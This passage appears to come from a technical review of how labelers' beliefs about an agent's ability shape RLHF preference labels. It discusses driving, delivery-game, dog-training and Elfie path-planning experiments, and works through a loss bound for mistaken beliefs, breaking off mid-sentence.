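Dandekar and colleagues report no mediation analysis, so their results do not show whether the people whose opinion of the car changed were the same people whose choices changed. Such an analysis would not have fully settled the question, because the researchers controlled which video each person saw but not what that person came to believe. Naturally anxious people might both rate the car lower and choose the slower clip, which would link the two even if the rating had no effect on the choice. Still, finding no link would have been a serious problem for the theory, and the study did not test for a link.

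### What else a crash video might change

A crash video shows that this car can crash, but it also reminds people that crashes happen and are terrible. Someone who has just watched one may choose the cautious clip out of a general fear of accidents, without forming any view of the car's skill.

The cliff road example shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. The long road is worth 6, arriving by the short road is worth 8, and a fall is worth −100. A labeler who thinks the chance of a fall is 1% values the short road at 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.92 and, with α = 1, chooses it 72% of the time. Suppose a crash video doubles the perceived chance of a fall to 2%. The short road is then worth 5.84, and the labeler chooses it 46% of the time. Suppose instead that the video leaves the perceived chance at 1% but makes a fall seem twice as bad, at −200. The short road is then worth 5.92,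 and the labeler chooses it 48% of the time. The labeler's choices are almost the same in both cases, although the video changed their view of the driver in the first and their view of how bad a fall is in the second.

If fear explains the results, the models that ignore the agent's ability could still be correct. For instance, a labeler who follows the regret model might give more weight to safety after seeing a crash while continuing to imagine a perfect driver.

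A labeler's fear of accidents, like a belief that the road is icy, need not change when the driver improves, and the fear might fade by the next day whatever the car does. A learning algorithm would therefore need to treat labels given out of fear differently from labels given out of distrust of the driver.

Dandekar and colleagues reply that their question was about the car's skills. This makes their interpretation more plausible, because the question directs people to think about this car rather than traffic in general. But someone can answer a question about skill and still feel uneasy about accidents, and that unease may influence their next 15 choices. Showing people a crash involving an unrelated car would be a useful comparison, because it would raise the same fear without giving any information about the car in the clips. If they became as cautious as those who saw the original crash,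 beliefs about the car's ability could not explain much of the increased caution.

Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees a crash and then repeatedly chooses between faster and slower driving could easily suspect that the researchers expect caution. The people who saw good driving could have guessed the opposite, which would widen the gap between the two groups and leave the control group in the middle.

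The clips probably worked against the priming. Participants who began with a low opinion of the car then watched it drive legally in all 30 clips (15 pairs). If people update their beliefs as they watch, the difference between the groups should have been largest on the early pairs, and averaging over all the pairs would understate the crash video's initial effect.

### The people and answers left out

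The attention checks removed 113 of the 259 people recruited, or 44%. Such checks are useful because a video cannot affect someone who does not watch it, and random clicking would blur any difference between the groups. However, they also mean that the results describe unusually attentive participants. Commercial labelers with hundreds of comparisons to finish may give an opening video less thought.

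Losing so many people is a bigger problem if the video influenced who passed the checks. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from luck, but they stay alike only if people fail the checks for reasons unrelated to what they saw. Suppose seeing a crash made some careless participants pay attention. More careless people would then pass in the crash group than in the other groups, and the remaining participants would differ in temperament as well as in what they had watched. This could have happened even though each final group has 46 people.

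Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that RLHF labels often do not reflect genuine preferences, and report that results in RLHF datasets shifted when they filtered out inconsistent annotators. They also cite decades of behavioural research in which people construct preferences on the spot from cues around them. On that view, a crash video could be another cue that influences a labeler's answer, and the answer need not be based on a careful prediction of what the car will do.

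The confidence filter raises a related problem because the videos may have affected how confident people were. Filtering by confidence could then create a large difference between groups that chose the faster clip equally often. Suppose both groups choose it on 8 of the 15 pairs. People who saw the crash are extremely confident about 2 of their 8 fast choices and 6 of their 7 cautious ones. People who saw good driving are extremely confident about 6 of their 8 fast choices and 2 of their 7 cautious ones. After the filter, the faster clip accounts for 25% of the answers in the crash group and 75% in the other group.

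In that invented case, the videos would still have changed how sure people were. But most RLHF datasets record which clip a labeler chose and not how sure the labeler was, so the videos would affect the trained agent only if they changed the choices themselves. To rule out the problem, one would compare how often each group reported extreme confidence in fast choices and in cautious ones.

The filter can also hide an effect. People are usually most confident when one option seems much better than the other, and a change in trust rarely reverses such a choice. Under the logistic rule with α = 1, a one-point shift in the score gap towards the faster clip raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to 73% if the clips were tied, but only from 95% to 98% if it was already 3 points ahead. By keeping the confident answers, Dandekar and colleagues may have removed many of the close decisions in which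 an opinion of the car would have mattered most. This supports their description of the analysis as conservative, but the filter could have biased the result in either direction, depending on how the videos affected confidence.

Participants' averages also differ in precision. Someone with 12 extremely confident answers has an average based on 12 choices, while someone with only one such answer has an average that must fall at one end of the scale. The ranking counts both people equally. This probably adds noise rather than favouring either group, and is another reason a moderate effect might not show up against the control group.

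### No direct replication yet

Dandekar and colleagues published the driving study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and no one seems to have repeated it since. A repeat would be valuable because the central result depends on 92 people, 46 who saw good driving and 46 who saw the crash, and on several decisions about which answers to keep.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a physical robot, reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for some participants and 25% for others. Participants could push the arm towards a better target whenever they chose, and the robot's competence affected when they did so.

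The robot study avoids one weakness of the driving study, because people learned about the robot's ability from 64 attempts at the task they were supervising, without seeing a dramatic video first. But pushing a robot's arm takes effort and corrects the current attempt, whereas choosing between two clips takes no such effort and corrects nothing in them. A person may leave a clumsy robot alone because helping it is tiring, which wouldn't be a reason to prefer one recorded drive over another.

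## Do other experiments on human feedback point the same way?

A labeler's trust in a driver can affect a comparison only if the labeler thinks about more than what the two clips show. So studies that never mentioned the agent's ability can still be relevant, because they can show whether people think about what would happen after a clip ends.

### Looking past the end of a clip

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons in a delivery game where a van moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the task. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers presented the points as dollars, taught the rules on practice maps, and had each participant drive the van twice on the real map. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step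 clips. Because the researchers set the rewards themselves, they could calculate what each preference model predicted without inferring the rewards from the answers.

They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 50. They dropped 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The second filter uses the preferences themselves, so it could favour one model over another. It probably doesn't here, because a collision loses 50 points inside the clip and is very bad by both partial return and regret.

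The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences. To find out whether anything outside the clip mattered, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs with the same difference in reward, for which partial return predicts the same answer. People's answers still varied with how much the van's position improved or worsened during each clip. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001) in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

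The researchers also tested how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. They averaged −ln(p), where p is the model's probability for the answer the person chose, so lower is better. The last column below converts each average back into a probability.

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
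| Separate weights for start, reward and end | 0.548 | 58% |

None of the models predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could answer "same". That counts as half a choice for each clip, and no model can do better than a coin flip on those answers. Compared with a coin flip, the regret model lowers the loss by 0.120 and the partial-return model by 0.073. The gap would probably be smaller for clips picked at random, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models favour different clips. But they also collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return model learn. Allowing for a constant share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the models.

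The model in the last row estimates how much weight people give to the start of a clip. With the weight on reward inside the clip set to 1, the fitted weights were −0.53 for the value of the starting state and 0.94 for the value of the final state. Regret requires −1 and 1, while the bootstrapped return requires 0 and 1. People therefore counted the van's final position almost as much as the points it had collected, and the weight they gave its starting position was about halfway between those the two models require.

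In the earlier pair of clips, one agent moves from 3 to 4 cells away from the goal and another moves from 10 to 9. With α = 1, the first clip has a 99% chance of being preferred under the bootstrapped return and a 12% chance under regret. With the fitted weights, the chance is 73%. This figure assumes that weights from the delivery game carry over to another grid, but it illustrates that neither formula quite describes how people treated the start of a clip.

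The choice of model also affected what an agent learned from these answers. When Knox and colleagues trained on batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always produced near-optimal driving.

### Whose driving did the labelers imagine?

This analysis calculates every state value as if the van will drive perfectly after the clip. The weight of 0.94 on the final state shows that people cared where the van ended up, but it doesn't show how well they expected the van to drive from there.

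Participants can give very similar answers whether they imagine a slow van or a fast one. In the earlier grid example, the total penalty for the rest of the trip is twice as large for the slow agent, which stands still on half its steps, as for a perfect one. If participants had imagined the slow agent and counted its future in full, the fitted weight on the final state would have been about 2. A weight near 1 could mean that they imagined a competent van and counted its future in full, or that they imagined the slow van and gave its future only half weight.

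Knox and colleagues did not vary what participants believed about the van, so their data cannot settle whether those beliefs affected preferences. Participants had driven the van and may have pictured their own driving. Either way, they could not have used exact optimal values, because the researchers designed the map so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is hard to find from most cells.

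An older experiment with Enduro, an Atari racing game, suggests that labelers look ahead. An agent that learns from the game's score struggles because it seldom passes another car by chance. Christiano and colleagues report that their labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on these choices did better than one trained by a similar method on the game's actual score. A labeler who favours a clip in which the car only gets closer to another car seems to be giving credit for a pass that has not happened yet.

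This is suggestive, but it rests on a single training run with human labels. Labelers may also give such credit because someone has told them to. In another task, with a simulated walking robot called Ant, human labels worked better than labels from a program. This was apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, an instruction they could follow without predicting anything.

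In some simulated robot tasks in the same paper, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The labels in this case came from a program that compared only the true rewards inside each clip, so any such effect must have arisen when the neural network fitted the reward function. A learned reward function that favours such behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the labelers considered what would happen after the clip.

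### Rating a dog with a reputation

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, varied what people believed about an agent while keeping the behaviour being judged the same. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as quickly as possible without stepping on green cells. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

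After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels on the slider ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. On the first two of three walks, the dog behaved as its reputation suggested. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was identical for all participants.

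| Dog's reputation and earlier walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when a bad dog took it and to punish it when either of the other two did. Only the bad dog's ratings differed reliably from the others (p < 0.01 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The gap between the bad and alright dogs was large, about 1.2 standard deviations.

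Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could be because they respond to the agent's progress or because they get tired. Tiredness cannot explain the dog result, because everyone had sat through the same number of walks. But the dog's reputation always matched its behaviour on the first two walks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being told about a dog from the effect of watching it. Participants with a bad dog had also just watched it behave badly for two walks, so a mediocre step could have looked good by contrast, even if they had no expectations about what the dog would do next.

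MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. They built a learning algorithm on this idea called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = η f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s),

where f is the trainer's feedback, η sets the size of the change, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more probable and negative feedback makes it less so. If f equals the advantage under the current policy, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

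The advantage idea explains some habits of good trainers. Praise should fade as an agent masters an action, because an action the agent always takes is no better than its usual behaviour. A flawed action can deserve praise early in training and criticism later, once the agent has learned something better. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward would learn the wrong thing from both patterns. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned a behaviour because its trainer had stopped praising it.

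The dog data fit this account only partly. When an alright dog takes the alright route, it does what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is zero, but its mean rating was −18.3, reliably below zero. The good dog, which had got worse, should have received the lowest ratings, but its mean was slightly higher than the alright dog's. Perhaps people were annoyed that the alright dog had learned nothing from two rounds of correction, or judged every dog partly against the ideal route. The experiment gives much stronger support to the general claim that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour than to the exact formula.

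COACH also involves a belief about the agent, although the paper does not present it that way. Trainers cannot observe the agent's policy directly, so they have to estimate it by watching the agent act. They therefore judge the advantage under a policy they imagine, as in the belief-based model. However, the COACH trainer estimates the agent's current policy, while the belief in Dandekar and colleagues' model is about the policy the agent will have after training.

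### Why the dog's reputation might not affect a comparison

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) treats ratings of single actions and preferences between two behaviours as separate kinds of guidance. People rating a single action need something to compare it with, and they seem to use the agent's past behaviour, whereas people choosing between two clips can compare the clips with each other.

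Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first step of the shortest route is worth 10, the alright step 6 and a step towards the green cells 0, and that all three dogs would behave equally well afterwards. Judged against each dog's usual behaviour, the alright step is rated 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good dog. The step along the shortest route is rated 10, 4 and 0. The ratings depend heavily on the dog, but the shortest route's rating is always 4 higher. With α = 1, a labeler comparing the two steps would choose the shortest route 98% of the time whichever dog it was, because the baseline, the value of the dog's usual behaviour, cancels when both clips start in the same place.

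The cancellation depends on that common start, which many RLHF comparisons lack. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their agents to a chosen state, so their clips generally began in different situations. For example, one clip might show the alright step, worth 6, from a place where the dog usually achieves 0, while another shows a step worth 10 from a place where it usually achieves 10. A labeler who fully subtracts the baseline scores them 6 and 0 and prefers the weaker step, because it was an improvement. If the labeler subtracts only about half of the baseline, the weight Knox and colleagues measured, the scores are 6 and 4.7, which is close to a tie.

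A dog's reputation could also affect a comparison between options that begin from the same point, if good and bad dogs would behave differently afterwards. For example, a labeler might accept a shortcut past the green cells from a good dog but not from a bad one, which would probably wander into them. The driving study looked for this kind of effect. The dog experiment does not test it, because participants rated one step at a time and never chose between a bold step and a cautious one.

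### Telling people that the ground is slippery

A randomised trial with 211 participants is closer to the driving study, because it changed a belief about danger and then recorded choices between paths. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked people to help plan routes for Elfie the Elf, a character who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The maps had 6 rows, 12 columns and 12 to 25 holes.

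The researchers worked out the best routes for two versions of every map, one with stable ground and one with slippery ground. On stable ground, Elfie always goes where she means to. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of sliding into a hole from each tile next to it. A route past three such tiles would end in a fall about 70% of the time, so the best route on slippery ground keeps away from the holes even if it is longer.

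Participants first saw both a grassy landscape and an icy one, and the researchers then assigned each person to one of the two at random. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan along the edge and on a plan away from it, and they drew routes of their own. These answers recorded how cautious each person was at the outset. Each participant then received one of two messages, also at random. One told them to relax because the ground was stable. The other warned them to be careful because the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. They rated the danger again and played three games in random order:

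- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one based on the best plan for stable ground and the other on the best plan for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and plan again from there.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the games whether the ground was slippery. This avoids a problem in the driving study, where the clips could have restored people's trust in the car.

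To put all three games on one scale, the researchers measured how far each participant's route was from the best routes for each kind of ground. The score was

(distance from stable-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2,

where 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. A higher score means a more cautious route. They then standardised the scores, so that a difference of 1 is one standard deviation.

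### How much of the effect went through the belief

Shaheen and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which the driving study lacks. They multiplied the message's effect on the rating of danger by the rating's link to caution among people who had read the same message. To estimate the uncertainty of this product, they drew 20,000 random values for each of the two estimates, based on its margin of error, and multiplied the values in pairs.

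| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe message on perceived danger | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived danger on caution | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Safe message on caution, through perceived danger | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Safe message on caution, by other routes | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Negative numbers mean that people who read the safe message saw less danger, or planned less cautiously, than people who read the warning. Neither interval for the effect through perceived danger includes zero. The total effect is the sum of the effect through belief and the last effect in each column. Perceived danger accounts for about 56% of the total on grass and 33% on ice.

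Nervous people might still rate the edge as more dangerous and also avoid it for some other reason. This is less of a problem here than in a simple survey, because the analysis accounts for each person's danger ratings and routes from before they read the message. Someone who was nervous throughout would have shown it in those earlier responses.

The remaining direct effects have at least two plausible explanations. One is that people did what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but a message that begins by telling people to be careful is still quite close to an instruction. The other is that one answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of a belief. If the rating misses part of what a person believes about the ground, the analysis counts the effect of that part as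 direct. The direct effects may therefore include some of the beliefs' influence, and they don't show that beliefs mattered less than the table suggests.

Shaheen and colleagues found no reliable difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions, in either the effect of perceived danger or the direct effect of the message. They conclude that the relationship is robust across types of feedback. This is a reasonable summary of the direction of the results, but it doesn't show that the effects are equal. The same is true of the two landscapes, grass and ice. The effect through belief was 0.267 larger on grass, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.641 larger on grass to 0.102 larger on ice, so the true difference could be substantial.

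Participants also became slightly less cautious in the icy landscape. Their scores were 0.168 lower in the third game than in the first, although they had learned nothing new about the ground. The strong wording of the messages, which described the ground as either completely safe or extremely slippery, may also have increased the effects. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions are often subtler. Most participants were undergraduates, and 97% were affiliated with one university.

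### Is a slip Elfie's fault?

The warning told participants that Elfie "could accidentally slip off a cliff" if her plan took her past an edge. The rest of the message attributes this risk to the tiles, though the quoted phrase alone could suggest that Elfie is clumsy. Shaheen and colleagues treat the belief as one about the environment's dynamics, and they contrast their trial with Dandekar and colleagues' work on beliefs about the agent's capabilities.

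The message supports this reading, but the ratings cannot confirm it. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip, so someone who thought the ground was slippery could give the same rating as someone who thought Elfie had poor balance. The two beliefs can also predict exactly the same falls, as with the noisy agent and the slippery world.

To separate the two beliefs, an experiment would have to change Elfie and keep the ground the same. Shaheen and colleagues changed only the description of the ground. Their trial shows that the danger people expect affects their comparisons, but not that people adjust that expectation to the agent's skill.

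The danger also comes at a different point than in the delivery game. Elfie's plans ran from the start to the cookie, so participants had to judge whether she would survive the plan itself, with nothing left to predict afterwards. In the delivery game, the van had already completed the moves in the clip, and people considered what its final position was worth. The Elfie trial therefore supports the cliff-road worry about a fall during the clip, while the delivery data support the worry about what happens afterwards.

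### When a low opinion leads to praise

In the dog experiment, people rated the dog more generously when it had a poor reputation. In the driving study, people were less willing to choose the car's bolder manoeuvres after a crash video than after a video of good driving. One model can produce both results, even though they may seem to conflict, because ratings and choices depend on the advantage in different ways.

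In the risky-or-safe problem, the safe action is worth 0. A labeler who thinks the agent always takes the risk, and expects it to win 90% of the time, values its usual behaviour at 0.72. A single safe action is worse than that, so it earns a rating of −0.72. If the labeler expects the agent to win only 30% of the time, its usual behaviour is worth −0.36 and the same safe action earns 0.36. The labeler with the low opinion therefore praises an action that the other would criticise, much as happened with the dog. In a choice between the two actions, the risky one is worth 0.72 more than the safe one if the labeler thinks the agent is capable, and 0.36 less if the labeler thinks it is poor. A low opinion of the agent therefore makes the labeler more cautious, as in the driving study.

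When people know what an agent usually does, they may adjust the baseline they judge it against. A change in that baseline alone changes their ratings, but not their choices between behaviors that start from the same point. The dog experiment may have detected this kind of change, so its large effect is a poor guide to how much an agent's reputation would change the choices that most RLHF systems learn from.

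## Does a wrong belief about the agent make the trained agent worse?

A labeler who thinks a car drives badly may choose the slower clip, but this harms training only if the slower clip was the wrong choice. If the car will still drive badly after training, that labeler gave the better label. We therefore need a standard for what the labeler should have believed before we can call a belief harmful.

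For Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best post-training policy that the agent can achieve. This belief need not be accurate, because only its effect on the labels matters, and a false belief may lead to the same labels as a true one.

### When labelers should assume a perfect agent

In the risky-or-safe problem, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and the safe action 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. If every state gets unlimited labels, the labels contain no errors and the agent can carry out whatever it learns, it will learn to win from the risky state. The risky action is then worth 0.9, so the labeler should prefer it even if the agent currently loses every time. A labeler who judged the agent by its current ability would teach it to avoid the risky state, when it could have learned to win from there.

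Dandekar and colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, labelers should imagine a perfect agent, as in the regret model. But the conditions are hard to meet, and the conclusion may not hold if any of them isn't met.

Suppose labels are scarce, so the developer can afford comparisons only for the first choice, and the risky state offers three actions, only one of which wins. An agent that has learned nothing about the risky state picks at random there and wins a third of the time, so the risky action is worth 0.9 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.3, and the labeler should prefer the safe action. If the developer later pays for comparisons in the risky state too, the labeler should prefer the risky action again. Whether a labeler's belief is ideal therefore depends partly on labels that other people have not yet given.

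An agent may also have limits that more labels can't remove, such as imprecise steering. On the cliff road, the short route is worth 8 − 108p, where p is the chance of a fall, and the long route is worth 6. If the car still has a 5% chance of falling after training, the short route is worth 2.6, so a labeler who assumes perfect driving and favors that route loses 3.4. A labeler who sends a flawless car the long way loses 2. The loss from overconfidence grows quickly as the chance of a fall rises, while the loss from excessive doubt never exceeds 2. In this example, labelers who are unsure about the car have good reason to lean towards caution.

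When labels are noisy, a labeler who overestimates the agent can give the right label more often than one who judges it accurately. Suppose the agent will win 60% of the time from the risky state after training. The risky action is then worth 0.18, which makes it the better choice. With α = 2, a labeler who knows the true win rate chooses it 59% of the time, while one who thinks the agent is perfect chooses it 86% of the time. Overestimating the agent makes the gap in value between the actions look larger, so the labeler picks the better one more consistently. This helps only if the risky action is in fact better. If the agent will win 40% of the time, the risky action is the worse choice, but the optimistic labeler still picks it 86% of the time, compared with 41% for the accurate labeler.

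### How much one mistaken value can cost

Dandekar and colleagues measure agent-labeler disagreement as the difference between the value that the labeler assigns to an action and the value that the ideal belief assigns to it:

δ = |Q^belief(s, a) − Q^ideal(s, a)|.

Their main theorem concerns a labeler whose belief differs from the ideal one at a single state-action pair. Training on this labeler's preferences costs the agent at most

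δ / (1 − γ)

in value, compared with training on the preferences of a labeler who holds the ideal belief. With γ = 0.9, a disagreement of 0.3 can cost at most 3.

The argument requires that the labels have no random errors and that training makes the agent take the action the labels favour in each state. Let π_I be the policy trained on ideal labels and π_L the policy trained on the mistaken labeler's labels. Since the two beliefs differ at only one pair, the policies can differ only in that pair's state, s. If the mistake is too small to change which action the labeler prefers in s, the policies are identical and the mistake doesn't make the agent worse. Otherwise, π_I takes an action a in s and π_L takes a different action, b.

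The next step is to turn this one changed decision into a difference in total reward. The tool is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 and which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses throughout its analysis. For these two policies, it gives

V^L(s₀) − V^I(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A^I(state, action)].

V^L and V^I are the values of π_L and π_I. The expectation is over the states that π_L visits and the actions it takes there, with earlier visits counting for more. The weight on each state is

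d^L(state) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t × (probability that π_L is in that state at step t),

and the weights of all the states add up to 1.

The proof of the lemma in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation that links summed advantages to the bootstrapped return. If the agent follows π_L but each step is scored by its advantage under π_I, the expected discounted sum of these advantages simplifies to the total reward that π_L collects minus V^I(s₀), which is the difference the lemma describes.

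In every state except s, π_L does exactly what π_I would do, so the advantage there is zero. Only the changed decision is left:

V^I(s₀) − V^L(s₀) = d^L(s)/(1 − γ) × [Q^I(s, a) − Q^I(s, b)].

The weight d^L(s) cannot exceed 1, so the loss is at most the gap in square brackets divided by 1 − γ. The last step of the proof is to show that this gap is at most δ.

The ideal belief ranks a above b, and the labeler ranks b above a. Only one of the labeler's two values is off, and it is off by δ. An error of that size can reverse the order only if the two actions were within δ of each other to begin with, so

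Q^ideal(s, a) − Q^ideal(s, b) ≤ δ.

If the ideal belief's values are also the true values under π_I, the gap in the loss formula is at most δ, and the theorem follows.

A small error can only mix up actions that are nearly equally good, so each mistake does little harm. In the worst case, the agent is in state s at every step and repeats the mistake forever, which multiplies the harm by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

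The damage can be greater when the labeler gets both values wrong. If the labeler overrates b by δ and underrates a by δ, they can prefer b even when a is better by 2δ. The same argument then gives a limit of 2δ/(1 − γ).

### Rare situations and noisy labels

Most decisions come up much less often than the worst case assumes. In an appendix, Dandekar and colleagues give a version of the bound that weights disagreements by how often the agent visits the states where they occur. If a car spends 1% of its discounted time in one kind of junction, a disagreement of 0.3 there can lower its return by about 0.03 with γ = 0.9, compared with the worst-case limit of 3.

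This suggests where accurate beliefs matter most. A labeler can be quite wrong about how a car behaves in snow without doing harm if the car will never drive in snow. But in the form of the lemma above, the visits that count are those of the agent trained on the mistaken labels. A labeler who overrates the car may teach it to take the cliff road, which it had always avoided. Driving records from before training would give that road almost no weight, even though the mistake does its harm there.

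Another version of the bound covers noisy labels, which contain chance errors. With these labels, a mistaken belief makes the wrong label more or less likely instead of simply reversing it. Under the logistic rule, an error of δ in the score gap changes the probability of a choice by at most αδ/4, which is 5 percentage points when α = 2 and δ = 0.1. The effect on the agent depends on how much the wrong action loses. If one label decides the agent's action, a 5-point increase in the chance of a wrong label raises the average loss by 0.045 when the wrong action loses 0.9, and by 5 when it loses 100. The noisy-label bound therefore includes a term for the true stakes, A_max, which the main theorem does not have.

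### A nearly correct belief that costs the full stakes

The last step of the main proof assumes that the values in the ideal belief are the true values of the agent trained on ideal labels. This may not hold. A belief counts as ideal because of the policy its labels produce, and many beliefs with very different values can produce the same labels.

An agent that always loses from the risky state should learn to play safe. With noiseless labels, any labeler who puts the agent's chance of winning from that state below 50% will teach it to do so. A labeler who believes the agent wins 49.9% of the time gives the same label as one who knows it never wins, so both beliefs lead to the best achievable policy. When several beliefs are ideal, Dandekar and colleagues measure disagreement from the one closest to the labeler's own.

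Now suppose the labeler thinks this agent wins 51% of the time, and no comparison shows the risky state, so training cannot teach the agent to win there. The labeler values the risky action at 0.9 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.018 and marks it as better than the safe action, which is worth 0. If any belief that gives the right label counts as ideal, the ideal belief closest to the labeler's is that the agent wins just under 50% of the time, under which the risky action is worth just under 0. The disagreement is then about 0.018, and the theorem limits the loss to 0.018/0.1 = 0.18.

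But the trained agent takes the risk and loses every time. Its value is −0.9, compared with 0 for an agent that plays safe. This loss of 0.9 is five times the supposed limit.

The theorem holds if we also require the ideal belief to be accurate about the trained agent. The risky action is then worth −0.9 under the ideal belief, the disagreement is 0.918, and the limit is 9.18. This limit is very loose because the agent faces this choice only once, at the start, and its weight d^L is 0.1. Including that weight lowers the limit to 0.918, just above the true loss of 0.9.

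| Ideal belief about the risky state | Disagreement δ | Limit δ/(1 − γ) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wins just under half the time | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Agent never wins (accurate) | 0.918 | 9.18 | 0.9 |

So a labeler can come close to giving the right label and still cause a large loss. In this example, lowering the estimate by slightly more than one percentage point would have produced the right label, yet the agent lost everything at stake. A belief close to the truth about the agent keeps the loss small, but it is harder to achieve than a belief close to one that happens to produce good labels.

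Requiring accurate beliefs also creates a problem when labels are noisy. An exaggerated belief can then produce better labels than an accurate one, as with the agent that wins 60% of the time, so the accurate belief may not give the best results. In the main theorem, the accurate belief and the belief that gives the best results are the same only by assumption.

Noise also makes the 51% labeler less harmful in a small dataset. With α = 2, this labeler chooses the risky action 50.9% of the time, so a few labels leave the agent's decision close to a coin flip. More labels make the wrong decision more likely, but it would take roughly 8,400 for the majority to favour the risky action with 95% probability. By comparison, a labeler who knows that the agent always loses chooses the risky action 14% of the time, and the majority of five such labels is wrong about 2% of the time.

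### How the simulated agent learned from labels

Dandekar and colleagues used a grid-world simulation with computer-generated labels to test whether mismatched beliefs harm an agent. The agent is ε-greedy, so it takes random actions with probability ε however well it learns. The simulated labeler judges the agent's actions by assuming a value of ε that may differ from the true one.

The agent learned from these labels by contrastive preference learning, a method that Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, designed for labels that follow the regret model. It does without a reward function and adjusts the policy directly, so that the actions in preferred clips become more likely than the actions in rejected ones. It uses the logistic choice rule, with the score

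score(σ) = τ Σ γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t),

where π is the policy being trained and τ is a temperature set by the researchers.

The formula relies on a result about agents that earn a bonus for keeping their behaviour varied. For such an agent, the optimal advantage of an action equals τ times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it. Hejna and colleagues therefore replaced the unknown advantages in the regret model with the agent's own action probabilities and fit those to the labels. They prove that the method recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited labels that follow the regret model.

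When two one-step clips start in the same state, only two actions are available and τ = 1, the trained agent takes each action as often as labelers chose it. If labelers pick the risky clip 81% of the time, the agent learns to take the risk 81% of the time. The method cannot distinguish whether the other 19% came from doubts about the agent, careless answers or a dislike of risk. Methods that estimate the labeler's beliefs separately are designed to remove this limitation.

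With limited labels, many policies fit the data equally well. For example, suppose a state has three actions, and the labels compare only the first two and favour the first by four to one. A policy with probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0% and one with 8%, 2% and 90% both fit these labels, because each makes the first action four times as likely as the second. But the second policy usually takes the action that no one has judged. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the first policy gives the observed preference a modified probability of 64% and the second gives it 36%, so training favours the first.

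This matters for the ideal belief because the labeler has to predict what the agent will do in states the labels do not cover. That behavior depends partly on details of the training method, such as λ, which a labeler is unlikely to know about.

### What happened when the labeler misjudged the noise

Dandekar and colleagues used four levels of actual noise and the same four levels of assumed noise, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which makes 16 combinations. They used a discount factor of 0.7 and 20 random seeds. The assumption that led to the highest return at each level of actual noise was:

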